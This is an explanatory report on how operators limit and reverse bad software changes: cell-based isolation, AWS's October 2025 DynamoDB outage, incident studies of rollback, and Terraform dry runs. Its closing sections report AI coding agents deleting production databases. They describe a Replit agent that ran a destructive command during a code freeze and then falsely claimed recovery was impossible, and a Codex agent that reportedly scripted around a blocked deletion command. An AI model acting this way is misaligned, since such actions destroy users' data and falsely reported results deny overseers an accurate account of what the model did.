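Cells can contain both kinds of fault. The router sends a poison request only to the sender's cell, and if operators update one cell at a time, a bad version affects only that cell's customers. Cloudflare applies the same idea by running separate copies of Workers for different groups of customers. The boundary matters most when a bad version returns wrong answers or corrupts data, because retries don't help in those cases. Updating one fixed pair of servers exposes 25% of customers to the fault, while updating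 two servers in the shuffled fleet exposes 46%. AWS says operators can use shuffle sharding within a cell, but not across cells, since that would break the cells' independence.

Route 53 handles this problem by updating its locations in a chosen order. AWS's *Organizing Software Deployments to Match Failure Conditions* describes the method as it worked when Route 53 had just over 50 locations. The first wave updates a single location, which AWS chose because slowdowns show up early on its hardware, the oldest in the system. Later waves cover several locations but only one stripe, so a bad version affects at most one of a customer's four name servers. The early waves are usually at least 24 hours apart.

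This protects customers well from a version that stops replying, but less well from one that gives wrong addresses, because resolvers cache those answers and keep returning them. AWS therefore treats a wrong answer as worse than no answer.

### What cells cost

AWS says an operator with 30 servers may still need only 30 after dividing them into cells, but that depends on how much spare capacity the operator wants. A pool of 30 servers can run at up to 97% of capacity and still survive the loss of one. A cell of three has to stay below 67% to survive the same loss, so the operator would need about 45% more servers for the same traffic. Larger cells need less spare capacity but expose more customers to each fault.

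Some customers outgrow a cell. If a cell can handle 10,000 requests a second and one retailer sends 12,000, the operator can't solve the problem just by adding another cell. It could build the retailer a larger cell, but would lose the benefit of a standard, tested size. It could also divide the retailer's traffic by country as well as by account number, but a report on all the retailer's sales would then need data from several cells. AWS says a surprising number of customers will pay for their own cell, which helps when a customer is large but still fits in one.

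To move a customer between cells, the operator copies the data to the new cell, makes the new copy the official one, redirects requests to it, and deletes the old copy. Before the new copy becomes the official one, the operator can abandon the move without losing anything. After the new cell has accepted orders, going back requires copying those orders to the old cell, much like the later phases of a schema change. AWS advises building a tool for these moves from the start, because even a good initial arrangement will need adjusting as customers grow.

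Cells also don't normally take over for each other when one fails. If a cell runs in only one zone and that zone loses power, the cell's customers lose service unless the operator keeps a second copy of their data elsewhere. AWS therefore recommends cells mainly for services where an outage affecting all customers would be unacceptable.

### October 2025: one DNS record for a whole region

On the night of October 19, 2025, an outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region (us-east-1) showed how a shared dependency can defeat this kind of isolation. It began when software erased the list of addresses for Amazon's DynamoDB database there. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how three independent programs in separate zones failed to prevent it.

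A program called the DNS Planner regularly produced a plan listing the machines that should receive DynamoDB traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied these plans to Route 53. Each copy ran in its own zone, so a power failure in one zone would leave two running. But all three copies updated the same records, and AWS used a single plan for the whole region because this made capacity easier to manage.

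The sequence is easier to follow with invented plan numbers:

1. The first Enactor checks that plan 100 is newer than the one in use, starts applying it and is badly delayed.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans, and the second Enactor applies plan 130.
3. The first Enactor finally reaches DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrites plan 130 with plan 100. Its earlier check is now out of date.
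4. The second Enactor, which is deleting old plans, deletes plan 100 while it is in use.

DynamoDB's regional name then had no addresses. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system. The fault came from two Enactors working on the same record, so adding more would not have helped. Repeating the check immediately before each update, or refusing to delete a plan in use, could have prevented the fault.

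New connections to DynamoDB began failing at 23:48 Pacific time. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the DNS records at 02:25. But other AWS services in the region depended on DynamoDB, and the wider disruption lasted until 14:20, about 14 and a half hours in total.

The longest delays involved EC2, which rents out virtual machines. Machines already running were unaffected, as AWS intends when a control plane fails. To start a new one, EC2 needs a current record, called a lease, for the physical server that will run it. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down because EC2 renews them through DynamoDB. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, similar to the herd effect that slowed Google's recovery in June. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of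 the machines that managed the leases, and by 05:28 EC2 had renewed them all. A backlog of network settings then delayed new machines for another five hours.

Because of that backlog, automatic health checks on AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, tested new machines before their network settings had arrived. The checks alternated between failing and passing, and the system removed working equipment from service. Engineers turned off automatic failover at 09:36 to stop this.

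Most of the damage stayed within the region. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But for about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries with one common type of login in any region, because a defect made Redshift contact Northern Virginia to check those users' groups.

AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and to add a test of EC2's lease recovery. AWS did not say in its summary whether it had divided DynamoDB into cells. If it had, customers would still have needed the single regional name to reach any cell, unless they used one of the service's other addresses.

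### Slack's zones as cells

Other companies have adopted these designs. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, added shuffle sharding to a database called Cortex after its staff read Amazon's article. After an outage on June 30, 2021, Slack spent a year and a half moving its most important services to cells.

A faulty network link between one zone and several others disrupted Slack for 48 minutes that day and for another nine minutes that evening. Slack ran copies of its services in several zones, but a single user request could require hundreds of calls between servers, many of them to other zones. If a request needs 100 successful calls and each has a 1% chance of failing, about 63% of requests will fail. Engineers could see on their graphs that one zone was the problem, but they had no quick way to stop using it.

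In the new design, each zone has every service, and a service calls only others in its own zone. Operators can drain a zone by sending users' requests elsewhere. Slack set a target of moving as much traffic as possible within five minutes, because it promises customers 99.99% availability, which allows less than an hour of complete downtime a year. Operators can move traffic in steps of 1%, so they can also test a repaired zone before relying on it. They don't need to know the cause of a fault before draining a zone, and they can send the traffic back if draining doesn't help.

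Slack's cells are less independent than AWS's definition requires. Some services can't stay within one zone, and in Slack's main database only one server at a time can accept changes to a given piece of data. Unlike AWS's cells, Slack's zones also take over each other's users, so they need spare capacity. If Slack drains one of three equal zones, each of the others has to carry 50% more traffic.

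Slack later found another shared dependency. All its live servers took their settings from one production environment in Chef, a tool that configures machines. New servers immediately picked up the latest settings, even faulty ones, and Slack might start hundreds of servers at a busy time. Slack's *Advancing Our Chef Infrastructure* describes how the company split that environment into six environments and assigned servers to them by zone.

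Slack doesn't report how many outages the cells have shortened. When it described the migration, most of its core computing was still in us-east-1, so draining a zone would not protect it from a region-wide fault.

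## How often rollback ends an outage: studies of many incidents

The outages at Knight, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare are well documented because they were large, so they can't show how often rollback works. Studies of larger samples mostly measure how often operators use rollback, rather than how often it ends an outage.

Suppose a company has 100 outages, and changes triggered 50 of them. Engineers try a rollback in 30 of those 50, and it ends the outage in 24. Rollback ended 24% of all outages and 48% of change-triggered outages, but it worked in 80% of attempts. Someone who saw only the 24% figure might think rollback usually fails.

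### Incidents at Microsoft and in AI services

Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, studied severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, the company's meeting and messaging service. Satarin (2023), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, a set of slides about the study, gives the share of the 152 incidents that each remedy ended:

| Remedy | Share of incidents |
|---|---:|
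| Rollback | 22.4% |
| Infrastructure change, such as adding capacity or moving traffic | 21.1% |
| Fix by someone outside the team | 15.8% |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% |
| Improvised fix | 11.8% |
| Code fix | 7.9% |
| None, because the fault passed | 7.9% |

Rollback was the most common remedy, used in 34 incidents (22.4%). With so few incidents, the true share could plausibly be between 16% and 29%.

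These figures don't measure how many incidents were triggered by changes. Code bugs, configuration bugs and deployment errors together caused 53%, but a bug can go unnoticed for years until something else triggers it, as Cloudflare's did. Subbu reviewed several hundred incidents in late 2018 and, in *Incidents*, classified them by trigger instead of root cause. The trigger matters more for rollback, because reversing a recent change won't help if the trigger was a surge in traffic.

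Rollback does better among the configuration bugs at Teams, where it ended 47% of those incidents and a configuration fix ended 21%. These percentages represent about nine and four incidents, so the difference is at most suggestive.

Rollbacks also ended incidents significantly faster than manual fixes to code or configuration. The comparison favors rollbacks, because engineers can roll back when they have a recent change to suspect, and the harder faults are left for manual repair. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues), Microsoft's own summary, charts the average times without giving the values. In 30% of incidents, poor documentation, poor procedures or manual deployment steps delayed the repair even after engineers knew the cause.

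The study excluded about 35% of incidents because they had no complete post-mortem. If engineers write less about faults they quickly rolled back, the study undercounts rollbacks.

An earlier Microsoft study covered 112 severe incidents in the Azure cloud, all caused by software bugs. Colyer (2019), in *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, reports that engineers ended 56% of them without patching the faulty code, which can be done by rollback or by other means.

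*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that engineers ended 15.2% of incidents by rollback, with 8.9% ended by rolling back code or libraries and 6.3% by rolling back configuration. They ended another 7.6% by adding or disabling a feature. Even if all of these feature changes were kill switches, rollbacks and kill switches together would have ended less than 23% of incidents.

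### Upgrade failures in open-source software

In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Zhang, Yang and colleagues examined 123 failures in eight open-source programs that store or process data across many machines. They searched the programs' public bug lists for the word "upgrade" and picked cases at random from the results. Two programs, Cassandra and HDFS, supplied two-thirds of the sample. Because the researchers chose only cases involving an upgrade, the sample can't show what share of all failures upgrades cause.

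These failures affected all or most users in 67% of cases, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures in general. In 77 of the 123 failures, the old and new versions formatted or interpreted data differently. About 60% of those 77 involved stored data, which is roughly 46 cases, or 37% of the sample.

The 37% probably includes some upgrades that operators could have reversed. In one failure, a new version of Mesos, which shares out machines among programs, crashed because it needed an ID that the old version had never saved. The old version could presumably still read its own file, so rolling back would probably have worked. In another, a new version of HDFS loaded an old record of the file system, left out part of it, and saved the incomplete record in its own format. The next time HDFS loaded that record, all the files were lost. Rolling back would probably have worked in HDFS too,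 but only before the new version saved anything.

Zhang and colleagues warn that operators may not report upgrade failures they fixed by returning to the old version. The sample may therefore be missing cases in which rollback worked.

Most of the failures would have taken little effort to find beforehand. Nearly 90% occurred every time, given the right versions and workload, and all could be reproduced on three machines or fewer. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a tool that looks for data-format faults in storage upgrades.

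### DORA's survey of software teams

*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses from June and July 2025. Respondents reported their own teams' change failure rate, which is the share of releases that degrade the service and need a repair. The median answer was between 8% and 16%, and about 38% of respondents put the rate above 16%.

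After such a release, 21% of respondents said recovery generally took less than an hour, and another 35% said less than a day. More than 40% said it took a day or longer, which would be unlikely if the industry routinely reversed bad changes in minutes. But the question covers rollbacks, urgent fixes and patches together, so DORA's results don't show which remedy was slow.

The survey also counts people's estimates, not deployments. Suppose one team makes 1,000 releases and 1% fail, while another makes ten and 30% fail. The average of the two rates is 15.5%, but only 13 of the 1,010 releases (1.3%) failed.

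Comparisons over time also need care. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), DORA regrouped its measures in 2024 because the change failure rate didn't fit well with the others. DORA moved recovery time from its stability measures to its speed measures and added a rework rate, the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a problem in the live system.

### Which figures can be compared

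| Source | What it counts | What it says about rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | 152 severe Teams incidents with complete post-mortems | Ended 22.4% |
| *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* | Incidents in AI cloud services | Ended 15.2% |
| Colyer | 112 severe Azure incidents caused by software bugs | Part of the 56% ended without a patch |
| Zhang and colleagues | 123 upgrade failures from public bug lists | Successful rollbacks may be missing |
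| DORA | Survey estimates by nearly 5,000 people | Combined with other repairs |

Only the 22.4% and 15.2% figures measure roughly the same thing, but they come from different services, and neither is a success rate. Google's figure of roughly 70% is the share of outages that changes cause, not the share that rollback ends.

### Five ways a rollback can fail

Individual outages suggest five reasons why an operator who wants to go back can't, or gains nothing by doing so:

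| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No supported way back | Reddit's Kubernetes upgrade, 2023 |
| Incompatible data | JSON records that the original version can't read |
| A fault that outlives its trigger | The overloaded database in Google's Iowa region, 2025 |
| Blocked access to tools | OpenAI's control-plane outage, 2024 |
| The wrong change reverted | Knight's removal of its new code, 2012 |

Two-phase deployment deals with the second type, but only if engineers plan for it before the release.

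Qian, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Vicious Cycles in Distributed Software Systems*, studied 33 failures of the third type, in which an event slowed a system down and the slowdown caused more such events. Removing the original trigger doesn't break this loop. Cached data can have a similar effect. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to incidents, describes a rollback after which the old version looked broken too, because a cache still held bad data. The engineer gave up on a rollback that might have worked.

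OpenAI's outage on December 11, 2024, illustrates the fourth type. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2024), *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, a new monitoring service made every machine in OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, which collapsed in most of the large clusters. Engineers needed the control plane to remove the service that had overloaded it, and the outage lasted more than four hours.

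The classification holds up fairly well, but two of its categories are too narrow. "Incompatible data" should include data that is wrong or lost. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2014 upgrade at the file-storage company Dropbox that caused severe data loss and took about two days to repair. "Blocked access to tools" should also cover the CrowdStrike outage, in which the company's staff could reach their own tools but not the crashed computers.

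A bigger limitation is that engineers can't roll back a change they haven't identified. In 2025, an automatic update to the Ubuntu operating system set off an outage at Heroku, which hosts other companies' applications. According to The Pragmatic Engineer (2025), a software newsletter, Heroku took 11 hours to isolate the problem and 23 to resolve it. For much of the outage, its engineers didn't know which change to revert.

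Some rollbacks are unnecessary, and these don't fit the classification. *Backstitch* (2026) describes a service whose reported response time rose by about 300% after a release on June 11, 2026. The owner rolled back the release, but customers' requests had not slowed. A library in the new version had been timing its own periodic calls as if they were customers' requests. The measurement would have returned to normal after the rollback, so a simple count would include this rollback among the successes.

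### Reddit, March 2023: no supported way back

On March 14, 2023, an upgrade to a Kubernetes cluster took Reddit down for 314 minutes because a name had changed, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages*.

Kubernetes attaches labels to machines so that other software can find them. The machines that ran a cluster's control plane used to have a label containing the word "master". Version 1.20 introduced "control-plane" as the new term, and version 1.24 removed the old label, even from running clusters. Reddit's network settings used the old label to choose route reflectors, which pass routes to the other machines. After Reddit upgraded a cluster to version 1.24, no machine had that label, so the cluster had no route reflectors and its internal network collapsed.

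Kubernetes had in effect followed the expand-and-contract method that engineers use to change a database schema, adding the new name first and removing the old one later. Reddit's network settings still used the old name, a dependency that had been overlooked.

Testing on another cluster might not have revealed this. The cluster was Reddit's oldest and had its own peculiar configuration, according to iximiuz Labs' *Incident file*, a training exercise based on the outage. Geek Cookbook's *How a Kubernetes 1.24 upgrade broke Reddit for > 5h* (2023) quotes a passage saying that Reddit's engineers had also just reviewed an earlier Kubernetes upgrade that went slightly wrong. They had already resolved the cause of that problem, and this outage had a different cause.

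Kubernetes had no supported way to return a cluster to the earlier version. The engineers could keep looking for the fault in the broken cluster or restore its state from a backup, which would take a long time. They eventually restored the backup.

A much smaller repair would probably have worked, such as putting the old label back on the right machines or changing the network settings to use the new one. But either would have been a roll-forward and required a diagnosis the engineers didn't yet have.

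Suppose, as an invented example, that a restore takes two hours, and engineers could first spend another 30 minutes looking for a fault that they could fix at once. If they have a 25% chance of finding it, the expected outage is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 2.5 = 2 hours, the same as restoring immediately. If the chance is lower, they should start the restore. The two-hour estimate is unreliable if nobody has practiced restoring that cluster, which is why iximiuz Labs stresses testing restores in advance.

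### Why public post-mortems can't give a success rate

Public reports rarely cover bad releases that a canary stopped or a rollback fixed within minutes. Chameleon Cloud's *UpFuzz* notes that a large data center can make thousands of upgrades a day, most of which nobody notices. Even after an outage, most technology companies usually publish nothing about it, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

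Suppose a company makes 1,000 bad changes. Canaries stop 900 of them. Of the 100 that reach customers, a quick rollback ends 80, and the other 20 become long outages. The company publishes post-mortems for ten of the long outages and two of the short ones. A reader who counts the public cases will find that rollback worked in two out of 12, or 17%. The true figure is 80%, and the public count also leaves out the 900 changes that canaries stopped.

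Upgrade failures show a similar pattern in real samples. Zhang and colleagues report that upgrade failures made up seven of 198 randomly chosen failures (about 4%) in one earlier study. Hardware or software upgrades were involved in 16% of 597 public accounts of cloud outages, and software upgrade failures were involved in three of the five post-mortems on Microsoft's Azure blog. The share would increase like this if upgrades cause especially bad outages and companies write mainly about those, but the definitions and systems also differ, so selection may not explain the whole increase.

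A larger collection of public reports still has this bias. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) gathers 950 reports from five cloud systems, 832 of them with a recorded remedy. All 950 describe incidents that an operator decided to disclose, and 429 (45%) come from Atlassian. It argues that its coverage is at least comparable to that of companies' private data, and it does cover more organizations than any one company's records.

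To measure how well rollback works, a company would have to start from its changes instead of its outages. It could take a random sample of all releases and record whether a check stopped each one, whether the fault it found was real, whether anyone tried a rollback, and when customers and their data had recovered. Such records would make it much easier to judge Waze's estimate that canaries can prevent a quarter of incidents. KL and colleagues provide one part of this information by reporting Meta's review of false alarms.

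If rollback works 80% of the time, a random sample of about 250 attempts would be enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. An outside organization could do some of this work if the operator kept public records. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) traced 1,302 tasks and 2,203 code reviews at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, but it studied the repairs that followed incidents, not rollbacks.

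Even good records wouldn't show whether rolling back is better than rolling forward, because engineers choose between them according to the fault. Rolling forward can go badly. In 2012, while trying to end an Azure outage caused by a leap-day bug, Microsoft deployed an upgrade that was incompatible with a network component, causing another outage that lasted three hours. To compare the two approaches fairly, a company could plant the same faults in a test system many times and randomly assign teams to roll back or roll forward.

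## Terraform: showing a plan before applying it

Operators can't always reverse a bad change, so some tools offer a dry run, which shows what a change will do without making it. In a plan-then-apply workflow, a program lists the planned changes for someone to review, then executes that list. HashiCorp's widely used Terraform works this way to create and change cloud infrastructure such as servers, networks and databases.

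### Configuration, state, plan and apply

Suppose the online shop runs on AWS. Its engineers write configuration files that describe the infrastructure they want, such as three servers and a database called `orders`. Terraform keeps a separate state file, which connects each name in the configuration to a real object, such as the database with a particular AWS identifier. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes had no state file and put tags on the objects instead, but not every object can carry a tag. The state file also records which objects depend on others, so that Terraform can delete them in the right order.

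According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, `terraform plan` reads the current settings of the objects in the state file, compares them with the configuration, and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete to make the two match. Terraform does not change the infrastructure until someone runs `terraform apply`.

Engineers can save a plan and apply it later. Terraform then makes only the changes in that plan and doesn't prompt for approval, so they have to review the plan before applying it. If they run `terraform apply` without a saved plan, Terraform computes a new one and waits for someone to type "yes", unless they have used an auto-approve option.

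Terraform only looks up objects in the state file. If the file is empty, the plan will include creating the shop's three servers and database even if all four are already running. If an object is in the state file but no longer in the configuration, the plan will include deleting it.

### One line that replaces a database

Suppose an engineer at the shop adds one line to the database's configuration to encrypt its storage:

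```
storage_encrypted = true
```

In simplified form, Terraform's plan would be:

```
-/+ aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
    ~ address           = "orders-db-1" -> (known after apply)
    ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true   # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `~` marks a changed value, and `-/+` means that Terraform will destroy the database and create another. It has to do this because RDS, AWS's managed database service, can encrypt a database only when creating it, according to AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources*. The new database would be encrypted but empty. It would still match the configuration, which describes the database's settings but not the orders stored in it.

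A user on HashiCorp's forum ran into this problem in *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*. The user had set `prevent_destroy` in the configuration, so Terraform stopped with an error instead of producing a plan that deleted the database. The safe method is to take a snapshot of the database, make an encrypted copy of the snapshot and create a new database from the copy. The shop would also have to pause orders during the move, or copy across any that arrived after the snapshot.

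A plan may replace a database even when the latest edit didn't involve it. In *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, another user made a minor change elsewhere and got a plan to replace a database. The configuration already specified encryption, but the team had created the database from an unencrypted snapshot. A plan covers every difference between the configuration and the infrastructure, including those that existed before the latest edit.

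The last line of a Terraform plan counts the resources to be added, changed and destroyed, but doesn't show how serious a deletion is. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, replacing a randomly generated name produces "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". Replacing a single database would produce the same line.

### How accurate other dry runs are

Other tools carry out more of the real operation before stopping. In a Kubernetes server-side dry run, the control plane applies its usual checks to a request but doesn't save the result. A database transaction lets engineers make a change, inspect it, and then commit or cancel it.

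| Dry run | What happens before approval | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan | Terraform computes the changes but doesn't request them | Requests that the cloud provider will reject, and side effects |
| Kubernetes server-side dry run | The control plane checks the actual request, then discards it | Whether the program will start and keep running |
| Database transaction | The database makes the change but normally hides it from other users | Effects outside the database |

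The transaction is the most accurate of the three for changes to rows. If an engineer means to delete 12 test orders and the database reports 40,000 deleted rows, the engineer can cancel the transaction and keep the orders. But the open transaction may block customers from changing those rows. Some databases, including MySQL, commit automatically when someone deletes a whole table, so an engineer can't preview that deletion this way.

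The Kubernetes dry run can catch violations of server rules that a check on the engineer's computer might miss. The dry run doesn't start the program, so it can accept a request for software that doesn't exist or that needs more memory than any machine has. A Terraform plan is a prediction of how many different cloud services will behave, and a service's refusal may not appear until Terraform requests the change.

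### Unknown values and changes after the plan

Terraform can't show some values before the apply step. For example, AWS assigns a new database's address when it creates the database, so the plan shows "known after apply". According to a copy of Terraform's documentation on Mintlify, values already shown in a plan must stay the same during the apply step, while unknown ones can become known. Terraform reports an error if a known value changes, as a user describes in *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes*. Saving the plan therefore protects the values a reviewer has seen, but the reviewer can't check the unknown ones.

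The infrastructure may also change between the plan and apply steps. Each state file has an identifier, called its lineage, and a serial number that rises with every new version. A saved plan records both, and Terraform refuses to apply it if either no longer matches the current state file, according to *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. This check only compares state files, so if a colleague changes the shop's database through AWS's website, the state file stays the same and Terraform may still accept the old plan.

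Locking prevents two people from running Terraform on the same state at once, but it doesn't stop that colleague from making changes outside Terraform. The shop can reduce the risk by making all changes through Terraform and applying each plan soon after reviewing it.

Changes made outside Terraform are called drift. Terraform normally finds drift by rereading every object in the state file, but this can be slow. At 0.3 seconds each, reading 10,000 objects would take 50 minutes one at a time, or five minutes at Terraform's default limit of ten at once. Operators with large systems often turn this step off, so their plans rely on saved values that may be out of date. According to IBM, which now owns HashiCorp, even with the step on, a normal plan in version 1.2.0 or later reports drift only when it relates to something Terraform proposes to change. A separate "refresh-only" plan compares the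 state file with the infrastructure without proposing changes to the infrastructure.

### Wrong state files and missing effects

A state file can be wrong even when nobody has changed the infrastructure. IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug* describes a fault in two versions of Terraform that could empty the file while reporting success. The file can also become wrong when Terraform lacks permission to read an object. According to HashiCorp, some cloud services then report that the object doesn't exist, so the next plan proposes creating it again.

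By default, Terraform stores its state file in the folder where someone runs the command, which may be on a laptop. HashiCorp recommends that teams store the file remotely so that everyone uses the same one. Engineers should also keep old versions of the file and stop if a plan would create things they know already exist.

A plan can also omit important effects of a deletion. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* says that deleting a database also deletes its automated backups, though not manual snapshots. Customers can choose to keep them, but OpenFabr's *Resource*, an older copy of Terraform's documentation, lists deletion as the default. A reviewer who sees only the database in the plan may not realize that its automated backups will be deleted too.

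Deletion protection makes the cloud provider refuse to delete an object until someone turns the protection off. AWS enforces it on its website, on the command line and in requests from programs, according to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018). AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says it is on by default for databases created through the website, while OpenFabr's copy lists it as off by default in Terraform. An engineer who moves from the website to Terraform could therefore lose this protection without noticing.

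Terraform's own `prevent_destroy` setting works earlier, by rejecting any plan that would destroy the object. But the setting is part of the object's configuration block, and HashiCorp warns that if someone deletes the whole block, the protection is removed too and Terraform can delete the object. Using both settings covers that case, although a person or program with enough access can turn off both.

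### Plans that nobody reads

A plan for a hundred objects can run to thousands of lines, and reviewers may approve it without reading all of it. An Amazon engineer quoted in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar problem with code, saying that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

Software can read the plan instead. Terraform can export a saved plan in a format that other programs understand, with a list of actions for each object. A replacement appears as "delete" followed by "create", so a simple policy check could be:

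```
if the plan deletes any database: block it
if the plan deletes more than 10 objects: block it
```

The shop needs both rules because a cap of ten deletions would allow the encryption edit, which deletes only one object, and a rule about databases would allow a plan that deletes every server. Caps also help outside Terraform. A limit of ten would have stopped Cloudflare's address task in February 2026 long before it withdrew 1,100 blocks.

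Other checks look for missing deletion protection before anyone tries to delete a resource. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS database instances do not have deletion protection enabled* describes a check of Terraform code and plans. AWS's *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled* checks running databases, so it can find unprotected ones that people created without Terraform.

### How a course platform lost its database

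On February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to AWS with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. He founded DataTalks.Club, whose courses have attracted more than 100,000 people, and he teaches Terraform himself. By the end of the evening, he had lost the production database and automated snapshots of his course platform. He published his own account as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and gave more details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

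To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev had added the new website to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate, but he decided against it. He had also recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, though he thought it was in remote storage.

Claude ran a plan at about 10 p.m., and it listed about a hundred objects to create instead of the five or six Grigorev expected. The new computer had no state file, so the plan included everything the course platform already had. Grigorev was using a mode that let Claude act without asking permission, and Claude started to apply the plan while he was still wondering about the number. He stopped it, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

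Grigorev told Claude to delete only the duplicates, to leave production alone and to show him the list first. Claude began deleting them one by one with AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied an archive of his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed Claude to it so it could compare the two sets of objects. Claude unpacked the archive into its working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that this replaced the new state file with the one for production.

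When some duplicates were hard to delete, Claude proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes every object in the state file. Grigorev says in his own account that the idea seemed logical and he didn't stop it, and in the interview that he agreed to it. The command would have removed the duplicates if it had run with the earlier state file, but it ran with the production file and deleted the course platform's database, network, servers and load balancers.

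### Recovering 1.9 million rows

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev was calm at first because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m., but then he found that the automated snapshots had disappeared with the database.

Grigorev needed a more expensive support plan to open a technical support ticket, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support staff replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that was no longer visible in his account. AWS took about 24 hours to restore the snapshot, and he then used it to rebuild the database.

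He reports no permanent losses but doesn't say when AWS made the snapshot. If it was the previous night's, it would have been about 21 hours old when he lost the database, and any homework submitted since then would have been missing.

Customers can't rely on this kind of rescue. AWS's reference page for the deletion command says that deleted automated backups can't be recovered, while its user guide says that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days if the customer contacts support. According to OpenFabr's copy of Terraform's documentation, Terraform takes a final snapshot before deleting a database unless the configuration disables this. Grigorev doesn't mention the setting, but he had probably turned the snapshot off, as the documentation's basic example does.

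### Was the plan absent, wrong or unread?

Terraform made a plan before each of the two harmful commands. The first plan, to create about a hundred objects, was wrong about what existed because the state file was missing. Grigorev still recognized it as a useful warning, but Claude had begun applying the plan before he could react.

The second plan was probably accurate. `terraform destroy` lists what it will delete and normally waits for someone to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline includes an "auto-approve" command, so Terraform would have gone ahead without waiting. The list would have included the production database, though probably not its snapshots. Grigorev doesn't mention anyone reading it in either of his accounts, so the main failure that night was that nobody read the plan.

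Reading the plan quickly might not have been enough, because the duplicates came from the same configuration as the production objects and both would have had the same names in Terraform. The number of deletions would have been a better clue. Grigorev had interrupted the first command and Claude had already removed some duplicates, so only a few should have been left, while the production file listed the whole platform.

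He had asked to see a list when Claude was deleting objects one at a time, but later approved a command whose effect depended on which state file was in the folder. If Claude had saved the list of deletions as a plan before unpacking the archive, Terraform would have refused to apply it afterward because the two state files had different lineages. Setting `prevent_destroy` on the production database would also have blocked the command. AWS's deletion protection would have saved the database and its snapshots, though Terraform might still have deleted other parts of the platform, which were easier to rebuild.

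### Grigorev's new safeguards

Grigorev turned on both kinds of deletion protection, moved the state file to remote storage and gave the new website its own Terraform project. He also started making backups independent of both Terraform and the database. Each night, an automated job creates a new database from the latest backup and counts the rows in one table. This tests whether the backup can be restored, but not whether all the data is correct.

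He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs the commands himself. He doesn't blame Claude for the deletion, though, and still uses AI agents because they save him so much time.

Grigorev doubts that blocking particular commands would be enough. He recalls a social media post about another AI agent, Codex, which was blocked from using a deletion command and wrote a program to do the same thing. He thinks an agent should have no access to a production database. With a larger team, he would use separate AWS accounts for development and production, but he runs his project alone and has kept everything in one account, accepting the risk.

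## Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026: AI agents that deleted production databases

Grigorev had agreed to the command that deleted his course platform, but in July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted two other companies' production databases with commands nobody had asked for. Both companies got their data back, although one of the agents had said recovery was impossible.

### Replit: a code freeze made of instructions

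Replit runs a service where people build apps by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using it to build an app for its members. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

Lemkin had told the agent that there was a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. It says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent could still do everything it could before.

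heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. Commands with that name typically change a database's tables to match the definitions in the app's code, which can delete data. The agent reached live data because the app used one database for both development and production, which Lemkin had not realized.

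The agent then told Lemkin, falsely, that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Two months earlier, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had described a feature that saved an app's code and database together at each checkpoint and typically kept up to seven days of history. Soto works for Neon, which supplies Replit's databases. Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked, according to posts quoted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*. Fortune reports that he recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he started the rollback himself.

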